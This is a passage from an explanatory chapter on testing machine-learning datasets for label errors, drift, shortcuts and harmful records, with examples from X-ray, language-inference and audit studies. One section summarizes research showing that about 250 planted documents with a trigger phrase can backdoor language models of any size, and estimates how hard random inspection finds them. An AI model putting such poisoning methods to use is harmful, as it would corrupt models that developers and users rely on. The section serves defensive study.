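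Repairing the dataset can mean discarding much of it. Suppose the company wants half the images from each hospital to show pneumonia. Hospital A supplied only 1,000 healthy images, so the company can keep only 1,000 sick ones from there. Hospital B supplied only 1,000 sick images, so the company can keep only 1,000 healthy ones. That leaves 4,000 of the 10,000 images. If the company instead accepts a pneumonia rate of 20% at both hospitals, it can keep 6,250 images: all 5,000 from hospital B, plus 1,000 healthy and 250 sick ones from hospital A. The template has room for acceptable tradeoffs, and the company could settle the choice by noting there which requirement matters more. It could also collect more images of healthy patients at hospital A and sick ones at hospital B.

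The test of the labels shows how treating data as suspect can affect the pass mark. If exactly 5% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain 10 wrong ones on average. If the company allows 10 wrong labels, a dataset that bad will pass 58% of the time. If it allows only four, the dataset will pass about 3% of the time. But the stricter limit would also fail a dataset with 2% wrong labels 37% of the time, even though that dataset meets the requirement. Rereading more images would reduce both kinds of mistake.

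A dataset could pass all four tests and still be misleading. Suppose both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else with a fixed one. The type of machine would then predict the diagnosis even after the company had equalized the hospitals. Nobody wrote a requirement about machines, so none of the tests covers them. Finding out whether a model could exploit such a difference requires separate measurements on the images.

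The template for the testing report has a row for each requirement, with the result and a link to the evidence. It has a separate list of requirements that nobody tested, with a reason for each. Suppose the company also required every patient's consent, but hospital B has not sent the signed forms. Without this list, someone reading the report could easily assume that the team had checked consent. The template includes a question about whether the requirements are still relevant, since a dataset can pass every test against an outdated specification.

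### Checking each new batch automatically

Many companies retrain their models on new data every few hours or days, so nobody has time to test each batch by hand. Automated data validation runs simple tests on every batch. Some tests check the batch against a schema, which lists the columns each record should have and, for each column, the type of value, the permitted range, and whether a value may be missing. For example, a patient's age has to be a number and can't be negative.

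Other tests look for drift, a change in the data between batches. They may track a column's average, its share of missing values or its number of distinct values, or compare its whole distribution with that of an earlier batch. If the average age falls from 60 to 6 overnight, the software can raise an alert before anyone trains on the data.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, by Breck and colleagues, describes an early system of this kind at Google. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day, which shows that it was widely adopted but not how many faults it caught. Such a system is useful because machine learning programs tend to keep running when the data contains something unexpected. If a column suddenly contains only zeros, training may well continue and produce a worse model.

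In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues report on similar efforts at Meta, where pipelines had schema validation but still suffered many data corruption issues. For example, a bug that disables the sound in a new version of an app can corrupt every column related to audio while the values stay within their permitted ranges.

False alarms were another problem. With tens of thousands of columns, some are almost always unusual, and ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends can trigger alerts. A single fault can also set off many alerts because columns overlap. For example, three columns might record whether someone watched a video for one second, two seconds and five seconds. Engineers at the company had abandoned an earlier tool that needed constant adjustment. Shankar and colleagues cite work by Lwakatare and colleagues,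 who found that most engineering teams ignored data validation alerts.

Their own system, GATE, groups columns that tend to change together and calculates how unusual each group is on a given day. It then compares the day with the most similar earlier days that had no known problems and raises an alert if the difference is too large. The researchers tried it on about a month of data from each of two recommendation pipelines. They counted a day as corrupted if a model's performance dropped after training on that day's data.

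The researchers set each method's threshold to catch 90% of the corrupted days and measured what share of its alerts were correct. On average, GATE's share was 2.9 times that of an older method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other. This evidence is thin. The first pipeline had only about five to ten corrupted days, depending on how large a drop counted as corruption. On the second, as many as 59% of days were corrupted, so an alarm that went off every day would have been right 59% of the time.

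GATE also helped engineers locate a fault that they had been unable to find for several days. Most of the pipeline's more than 10,000 columns had at least one abnormal statistic, so the usual figures did not help. Many of the columns in the most abnormal group were related to audio, which pointed to an audio bug.

Tests for drift catch changes, so they miss faults that were there from the start. The imbalance between hospitals A and B would appear in the first batch and in every later one, and the software would treat it as normal. Schemas have the same weakness when software infers them from existing data, because whatever the data contains becomes the standard. The imbalance also wouldn't count as corruption under Shankar and colleagues' definition, which requires a drop in the model's score, because a shortcut improves the score on data from the same sources. Someone would still have to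 write the requirement about hospitals by hand.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires a version of this practice for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Companies must judge these qualities against the system's intended purpose, including the people and places it is meant for. They must also state their assumptions about what the data represents, examine it for harmful biases and identify gaps. For systems that involve no training, these rules apply only to the test data.

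The Act also requires the company to demonstrate compliance in technical documentation. If the pneumonia model were meant for any hospital in Europe, the company would struggle to defend the 80% and 20% as representative. But companies define a model's intended purpose themselves. If this one restricted its model to hospitals A and B, the same images might be acceptable, though the restriction would at least limit where the company could sell the model.

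The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment kept the main data requirements and moved the rules on sensitive data to a new Article 4a. Companies may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

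This rule is a compromise on whether a dataset should record patients' ethnicity. However, nobody can repeat the test after the deletion, so later reviewers will depend on the testing report.

As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The pneumonia model would probably fall into the second group. For some of these products, the European Commission can limit the data requirements where product law already gives equivalent or better protection.

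The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The Commission requested them from European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Article 10 sets no number for "sufficiently representative", so for now companies have to choose their own pass marks, such as the 5 percentage points in the X-ray example.

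## Testing a dataset for shortcuts

The company's requirements for its X-rays did not mention portable machines, and nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance. One way to find shortcuts that nobody listed is to hide the part of the input that the task depends on and see whether a model can still predict the label.

### Hiding the part that matters

Suppose the company blacks out the lungs in all 10,000 X-rays and trains a new classifier on the rest of each image. The classifier should score about 50%, the score it would get by giving every image the same label. If it scores 79%, something outside the lungs predicts the diagnosis.

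This is a partial-input test. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe it in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test record down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training records.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test records.

The result is only meaningful when compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. If 90% of the patients were healthy, a score of 90% would be no evidence of a shortcut.

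The test became well known in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The largest dataset for the task at the time was SNLI, with about 550,000 pairs. Crowdworkers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as an example of a contradiction.

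Without the premise, nobody can tell whether the hypothesis about pets on the couch contradicts it. Yet in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses, and it predicted 67.0% of SNLI's test labels correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

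The classifier had learned the habits of people writing quickly. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote that nobody was there or that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. They also mentioned cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For a hypothesis that follows from the caption, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal". For a neutral one, they often added a purpose, which made the sentence longer. The example in the instructions used some of the same tricks, so the dataset's makers may have accidentally taught them to the workers. No individual sentence was wrong, so someone reading the pairs one at a time would have had little reason to object.

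In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tested ten datasets with a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, not the premise. It clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. On one dataset, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system scored 80.6% using both sentences. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label.

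These results cast doubt on the scores of full systems. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabeled. The best of three systems they tested scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the field had overestimated its progress. Shortcuts probably explain only part of the gap, because the hard pairs may also include more ambiguous sentences and wrong labels.

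Replacing the crowdworkers with language models did not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on sentences that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on sentences from other models than on SNLI, so the models' writing may have similar patterns.

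Newer benchmarks have failed similar tests, including some for identifying which step caused an AI agent to fail at a multi-step task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that use only a step's position. In one benchmark, τ-bench, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the label was a convention, usually marking the point where the agent gave up. Where few failures have a decisive step, always choosing the last step almost always matches the label. On the failures with a confirmed step, the position rules did little better than chance.

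### What a failed guess leaves open

A dataset can still contain shortcuts even if a partial-input test gives a low score. Suppose the data comes from two hospitals, each with an old scanner and a new one. Hospital A uses the old scanner for sick patients and the new one for healthy patients, while hospital B does the reverse. If these four groups are the same size, neither the hospital nor the scanner predicts the diagnosis alone, but the two together always do.

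Feng and colleagues built an artificial version of SNLI on this principle. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A model that saw only one sentence could not use the code, while a model that saw both could score 100%.

They also found a natural example in the original SNLI, where a hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the new classifier solved about 15% of the pairs the first got wrong. For example, it labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the extra word was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but people in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

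Some dataset makers have run such classifiers during collection and discarded the records they could solve. This makes a dataset harder for those particular classifiers. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) reports that the best early score on SWAG, a filtered dataset for common sense, was 59%, and a larger model soon reached 86%. Its successor, HellaSWAG, was also filtered, and scores rose from 47% to 93%. Some of that progress may reflect real ability, so the scores alone don't show how many shortcuts remained after filtering.

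Filtering can also create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a team deletes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word will then indicate that a sentence is not a contradiction.

### Testing one word at a time

A partial-input test reveals that some shortcut exists but not which one. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that examines each word separately. They start from the strict assumption that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that requires understanding language. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reader still has to check for negation or sarcasm. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature.

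The test asks whether a word's association with a label is too strong to be chance. It uses the formula

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. SNLI has three balanced labels, so p₀ is 1/3.

Suppose a word appears 900 times, 400 of them in contradictions. The share is 44% instead of the expected 33%, and z is about 7.1. If another word appears nine times, four in contradictions, the share is the same but z is only 0.7, so the excess could easily be luck. Earlier analyses ranked words by a measure that depends on the share, so they needed arbitrary cutoffs to exclude rare words.

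Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a strict correction for the 28,000 words in SNLI, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. To exceed it, a word that appears 100 times would need the same label in 57% of its examples, while one that appears 10,000 times would need 36%. They found many more suspicious words than earlier analyses had, including very common ones. "For" and "to" had the highest values for the neutral label, perhaps because workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

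The same test would flag the hospital in the X-ray dataset. Hospital A has 4,000 sick patients out of 5,000, and the expected share is one half, so z is about 42.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who starts with equal numbers of positive and negative examples containing "amazing" but rejects a share r of the negative ones because they seem odd. For every positive example, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is 1/(2 − r), or two thirds if the writer rejects half of the negative examples. Producing more examples does not change that share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

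Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the flagged words affected trained models. They took a model trained on SNLI, gave it single words as input, and compared words with high and low z values for each label. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. They acknowledge that single words are strange inputs, so the same words may affect the model's predictions differently in a full sentence.

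### When almost every word is suspect

One objection is that natural language never meets this standard. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analyzed a small artificial grammar and found that words stop predicting the label only when several frequencies balance exactly. Each additional grammatical rule adds conditions, so almost every word in real text will correlate with some label.

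Eisenstein also argues that some of these correlations are worse than others. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might predict a positive review. A reviewer could easily dislike pizza, but is unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Relying on "pizza" is riskier because the word predicts the label without affecting it, and that correlation can easily disappear in new data. Recognizing this difference requires knowledge of the subject, which the z value doesn't capture.

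*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many suspicious features in language tasks affect the label, so a model that ignored them completely would make mistakes.

Balancing every word perfectly across the labels would still not rule out shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky give a dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the dataset passes the single-word test. A model could still memorize the four word pairs and then misclassify "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing every pair of words as well would prevent this memorization, but it would also leave the model nothing to learn.

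They add that some of these correlations are useful. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume they are. A dataset in which gifts made people unhappy half the time would teach a model less about the world.

The single-word test is therefore better at flagging possible shortcuts than at confirming them. A requirements specification can help the team judge the flagged words by stating what should not affect the label. In Eisenstein's example, the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors it names, so the team can look for actors' names among the flagged words and need not treat "amazing" as a shortcut.

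### Utility and detectability

Medical image datasets often record attributes such as the patient's age, the hospital or the date. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces an audit called G-AUDIT, which measures each attribute's utility, or how well the label can be inferred from the attribute alone, and its detectability, or how well a model can infer the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. Even if the hospital predicts the label, for example, a model can't use it when nothing in the image indicates which hospital the image came from.

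The X-ray example shows how the two combine. Someone who knows only the hospital can guess the diagnosis with 80% accuracy, against a base rate of 50%. A model has to work out the hospital from the pixels first. Suppose it gets the hospital right 99% of the time, with mistakes equally common among sick and healthy patients. When it identifies the hospital correctly, its guess about the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, and otherwise 20% of the time. Its accuracy is

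0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.794,

or 79.4%, so almost nothing is lost. If it could identify the hospital only 50% of the time, its accuracy would fall to 50% and the shortcut would be useless.

G-AUDIT measures utility as mutual information, which is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, with an adjustment for chance. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.28 bits before any adjustment. For detectability, the audit trains networks to predict the attribute from the input, using a network that did not train on a given record to predict that record's attribute. It then measures the mutual information between the predictions and the true values.

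Most sick patients in the example come from hospital A, so a network could seem to detect the hospital when it is only recognizing pneumonia. When the condition affects the image, as pneumonia does, G-AUDIT trains one network on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones, so that the diagnosis can't help predict the hospital within either group.

Drenkow and colleagues audited three medical datasets. The first, ISIC 2019, has 25,331 training photographs of skin lesions. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into malignant and benign.

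| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three most suspicious attributes describe the photograph, not the patient. The network could infer the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. These attributes are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. A team that only checked age, sex and skin color would have missed them.

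The utilities look small, so the researchers estimated how much damage a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an artificial mark to the images, varied how well it predicted the label, and trained a model each time. They tested each model on images where the mark pointed to the wrong label. AUC was about 0.2 lower on these images when the mark's utility matched that of the flagged attributes. This is a rough upper limit, because real cameras are harder to detect than the mark, and few new hospitals would reverse the association completely.

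The second dataset contained 5,201 excerpts from medical records, and the task was to identify language that stigmatizes patients. For two of the three types of language, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on the specialty could still treat women and Black patients differently, because all of the obstetrics and gynecology patients were women and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

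The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive care stays, and the task was to predict whether the patient died. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the data stored it as a negative number. Ventilator use was also highly detectable. Whether either one is a shortcut is a medical question. Ventilated patients tend to be sicker, so ventilator use may be a good predictor. But if another hospital puts patients on ventilators earlier, the same model could overestimate their risk. Both measures would be high whether or not ventilator use is a shortcut, so Drenkow and colleagues leave the final judgment to experts.

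They suggest that the audit could automatically find shortcuts that researchers previously discovered by looking at images, such as chest drains. But it can only test recorded attributes, so it would miss this shortcut if no column records which patients had a drain. Low utility also does not guarantee equal performance. Skin color has a utility of 0.000, which means it does not predict the label, but a model may still perform badly on dark skin if it was trained on too few examples.

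### From detectable to exploited

An artifact is detectable if a test can find it in the data, and exploited if a trained model's answers depend on it. The tests so far mostly show whether an artifact is detectable. To find out whether a model exploits it, researchers usually change only the artifact and see whether the model's answers change.

In 2018, Zech and colleagues tested for a shortcut by varying the rate of pneumonia at their two sources of X-rays, giving each in turn the higher rate. When the rate was 9.9% at the NIH and 0.1% at Mount Sinai, the network scored 0.849 on the pooled test but 0.683 in Indiana. When the rates were equal, the two scores were almost the same. Software at Mount Sinai had labeled pneumonia more liberally than at the other sources, but that can't explain why the network exploited the imbalance in both directions. The size of the drop in Indiana is uncertain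 because there were few cases there, but the rise on the pooled test is clear.

Within Mount Sinai, one of their networks also correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colors inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterward. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so restricting a model to one hospital would not have removed the problem.

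Cropping the images would not have removed the information that identified their source. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model might learn to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It could score well at every hospital and still fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet received a tube.

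In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the step from detecting a shortcut in text data to testing whether a model exploits it. In MultiNLI, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but this does not show that a model uses the word. Their system uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns and write each one as a short program. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and a third checks the edit. If the tested model becomes less confident in the associated label, the system counts the pattern as exploited.

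Ten patterns in MultiNLI reached this stage. The language model BERT exploited nine, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, exploited six. In a sentiment task, the system found patterns that predicted the label, but the models exploited none of them. Whether an artifact does harm depends partly on the model, so a team that changes models may need to repeat the test. Both models are small and old, and the results depend on language models making edits that change nothing else.

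Similar checks exist for benchmarks on failed agents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) moves one cue in the record of an agent's run and leaves the error where it is. If the model judging the run changes its answer, the cue must have caused the change.

### An artifact that a model apparently ignored

It is harder to demonstrate the opposite case, in which a model does not exploit a detectable artifact. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such a case in GooseReason-0.7M, a dataset of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. For each question, the dataset's makers hid part of a real text and had a language model write wrong alternatives. The correct answer is therefore always the original text, and a model could earn rewards by choosing whichever option looks least machine-written.

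Xin first gave a classifier five surface measures of each option, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. The classifier separated original from generated text with an AUC of 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.584 for mathematics and 0.583 for other sciences, but 0.416 for code. In the ten code questions Xin read, every wrong answer was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" replaced by ">". The dataset's description had not mentioned this.

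With so many options, a score of 0.416 is too far below 0.5 to be luck. This may be because near-identical options from the same question ended up in both the training and test data. The classifier would then tend to label a correct answer as incorrect, because the similar options it saw in training were incorrect.

To test for exploitation, Xin made a control dataset by having a language model paraphrase every option, right or wrong. For code, the model only renamed variables and changed the formatting, because paraphrasing might have fixed the deliberate mistake. Xin then trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the original questions and another on the control questions.

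Both copies answered paraphrased test questions and then the same questions with one wrong option restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned the shortcut from the original data, its accuracy should have fallen more than the control copy's. It fell by 0.021, while the control copy's fell by 0.027. Xin concludes that the artifact was detectable but that the model did not measurably exploit it.

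The experiment is too weak to support much more than that. Xin trained each copy only once, for 60 steps, and tested it on 900 questions. The two drops amount to about 19 and 24 questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and the two copies reached only 28.3% and 29.9% on the original questions. On the versions used to measure the drops, they scored between 19.1% and 23.3%, worse than guessing. The copies had barely learned the task, so they had little opportunity to learn a shortcut.

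The restored option may also have been a poor way to detect a preference for human text. A language model wrote all the wrong options, including that one, so a model that had learned to prefer human text would have no clear reason to choose it.

Xin acknowledges the short training, single runs and small test set, and says longer training might change the result. The experiment supports asking the two questions separately more strongly than it supports leaving such artifacts in the data. If a dataset is treated as suspect until tested, an inconclusive test for exploitation would not clear it.

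### Explanations that miss the unexpected

Another common way to look for shortcuts is to use explanation methods, which try to show what a trained model relied on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three types. Heat maps highlight the pixels that mattered most to an answer. Concept methods measure how much an idea chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the answer. Training-example methods list the training records that most influenced the answer.

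The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. For example, in a task about bone age, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. Other shortcuts were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they added it to images from other categories and required the model to switch to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

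When an image contained the tag, the heat maps usually highlighted it. But someone who did not suspect the tag might look only at explanations for images without it, which did not clearly show that the model relied on the tag. Heat maps and concept methods were both poor at detecting reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly. The heat maps could also raise false alarms, because they highlighted tags even for models that did not rely on them.

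The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier for dog breeds. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
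|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concepts clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when warned. The heat maps helped a little, since people who saw them rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, but a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop a hospital from using the flawed model.

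A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of method on that task.

More recent work tries to make explanations rely less on a person inspecting individual images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* divides images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each of three models. One is the model under test, another predicts a suspected attribute such as sex, and the third does the original task after training on balanced data. If the ranking for the tested model resembles the ranking for the model that predicts sex, the tested model may be using the same cues. The method works even when people can't see those cues, but it provides only correlational evidence, and someone has to suspect the attribute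 and have it on record.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a method for sound recordings that describes the suspected shortcut in words. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in training data, and models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four but described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models that had not learned a shortcut. This is a better result than Adebayo and colleagues found for images, but the test was small and used sounds the researchers chose. A faint difference between two microphones might be much harder to describe.

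## Inspecting records for errors, harmful content and planted data

The tests for shortcuts look for patterns across thousands of records, so they miss isolated faults such as a skull X-ray filed among chest X-rays or a single illegal photograph. To find these, someone has to examine individual records. A team can pick records at random, which shows how common a fault is, or use software to pick the most suspicious ones, which works better for rare faults but only for the kinds the software looks for.

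### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a share p of the records in a large dataset is bad. A randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − p, so a random sample of n records misses all the bad ones with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

The native speakers who read 100 lines of web text per language could easily miss a fault that affects one line in 100.

The formula also gives an upper bound on p when a sample contains no errors. Suppose a radiologist rereads n X-rays and finds nothing wrong with any of them. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of being clean. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

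After 300 clean X-rays, the upper bound on the share of bad ones is 1%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%, which still allows for 1,000 bad X-rays in a collection of a million. Lowering that to 100 would take 30,000 clean X-rays.

The calculation holds only if the reader recognizes every bad record. If the radiologist notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Reading more records doesn't fix this, because the same reader will keep missing the same faults.

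Few teams learn how accurate an estimate from their sample was, because that requires checking every record. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports such a check on a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Developers use the benchmark to test software that sorts documents into 16 categories, such as letters and invoices. An earlier study by the same group had sampled 16,000 of the training pages and estimated that 9.8% had a wrong or ambiguous label. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking every page and found such labels on 10.45% of the training pages.

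The sample therefore slightly understated the problem, by more than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category see more borderline cases. Some inconsistencies also show up only across many pages. For example, the dataset labels some press releases as news articles and even more as presentations. But for a fault this common, checking the sample gave nearly the same answer with a small fraction of the work.

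### Finding 250 documents among millions

Random inspection is much less effective against data poisoning, where someone plants records to teach a model something its makers did not want. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that are adjusted during training). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the training text, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

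The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of planted examples the attack needed.

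A behavior more complicated than producing gibberish might take more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish behavior survives the safety training that developers normally add. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and this behavior weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

If an attacker plants 250 documents among 10 million, the share of bad documents is 0.000025, so an inspector needs to read about 3/0.000025 = 120,000 random documents to have a 95% chance of finding even one. At a minute per document, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The inspector's work grows with the dataset, even though the attacker's stays about the same. With 250 planted documents in C4, a well-known collection of web text with 365 million documents, the inspector would need to read about 4.4 million for the same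 chance of finding one.

Finding one of the 250 planted documents leaves 249 in place, though it may show the team what to search for. A defense may not have to catch them all, because the attack failed in these experiments with 100 documents. A filter that caught 150 of the 250 would have left only that many, but an attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.

If data is presumed faulty until tested, passing the test can only mean that the remaining doubt has a stated limit. A testing report could state with 95% confidence that fewer than one X-ray in 1,000 has a fault a radiologist would recognize. Whether that is good enough depends on the fault. A pneumonia dataset with 0.1% wrong labels would be unusually good. But 0.1% of 10 million documents is 10,000, which is 40 times the number of planted documents the attack needed. Such a limit also doesn't cover records that look harmless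 to any reader but still change how a model behaves.

### Ranking labels by how suspicious they look

Targeted search ranks records so that reviewers read the ones most likely to be bad first. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a common method for finding wrong labels, also called confident learning. The method compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that record.

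Suppose an X-ray is labeled "healthy", but the model gives "healthy" a probability of 5% and "pneumonia" 95%. The X-ray's margin is −0.90, the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If another X-ray is labeled "pneumonia" and the model gives that label 45% and another label 55%, its margin is −0.10. The first X-ray has the lower margin, so a person should check it first. To decide how many records to flag, the method uses the model's predictions to estimate how many records with each label should have a different one. It adds up these estimates and flags that many records.

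Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. They showed each flagged record, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five crowdworkers. They counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. These are the results for six of the ten:

| Benchmark | Labels flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share confirmed |
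|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |

On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. At least 3.3% of all labels were wrong, and the true figure may be higher because nobody checked the labels the method had not flagged.

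A team that automatically deleted every flagged record would therefore lose about as many good records as bad ones. Automatically correcting labels would be risky too, because only 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet had a replacement label that a majority of workers accepted. For the rest, the workers disagreed, thought both labels applied, or thought neither did. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar mismatch between flags and human judgment in CIFAR-10, where human annotators had agreed unanimously about more than 30% of the flagged images.

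### When the model has learned the mistakes

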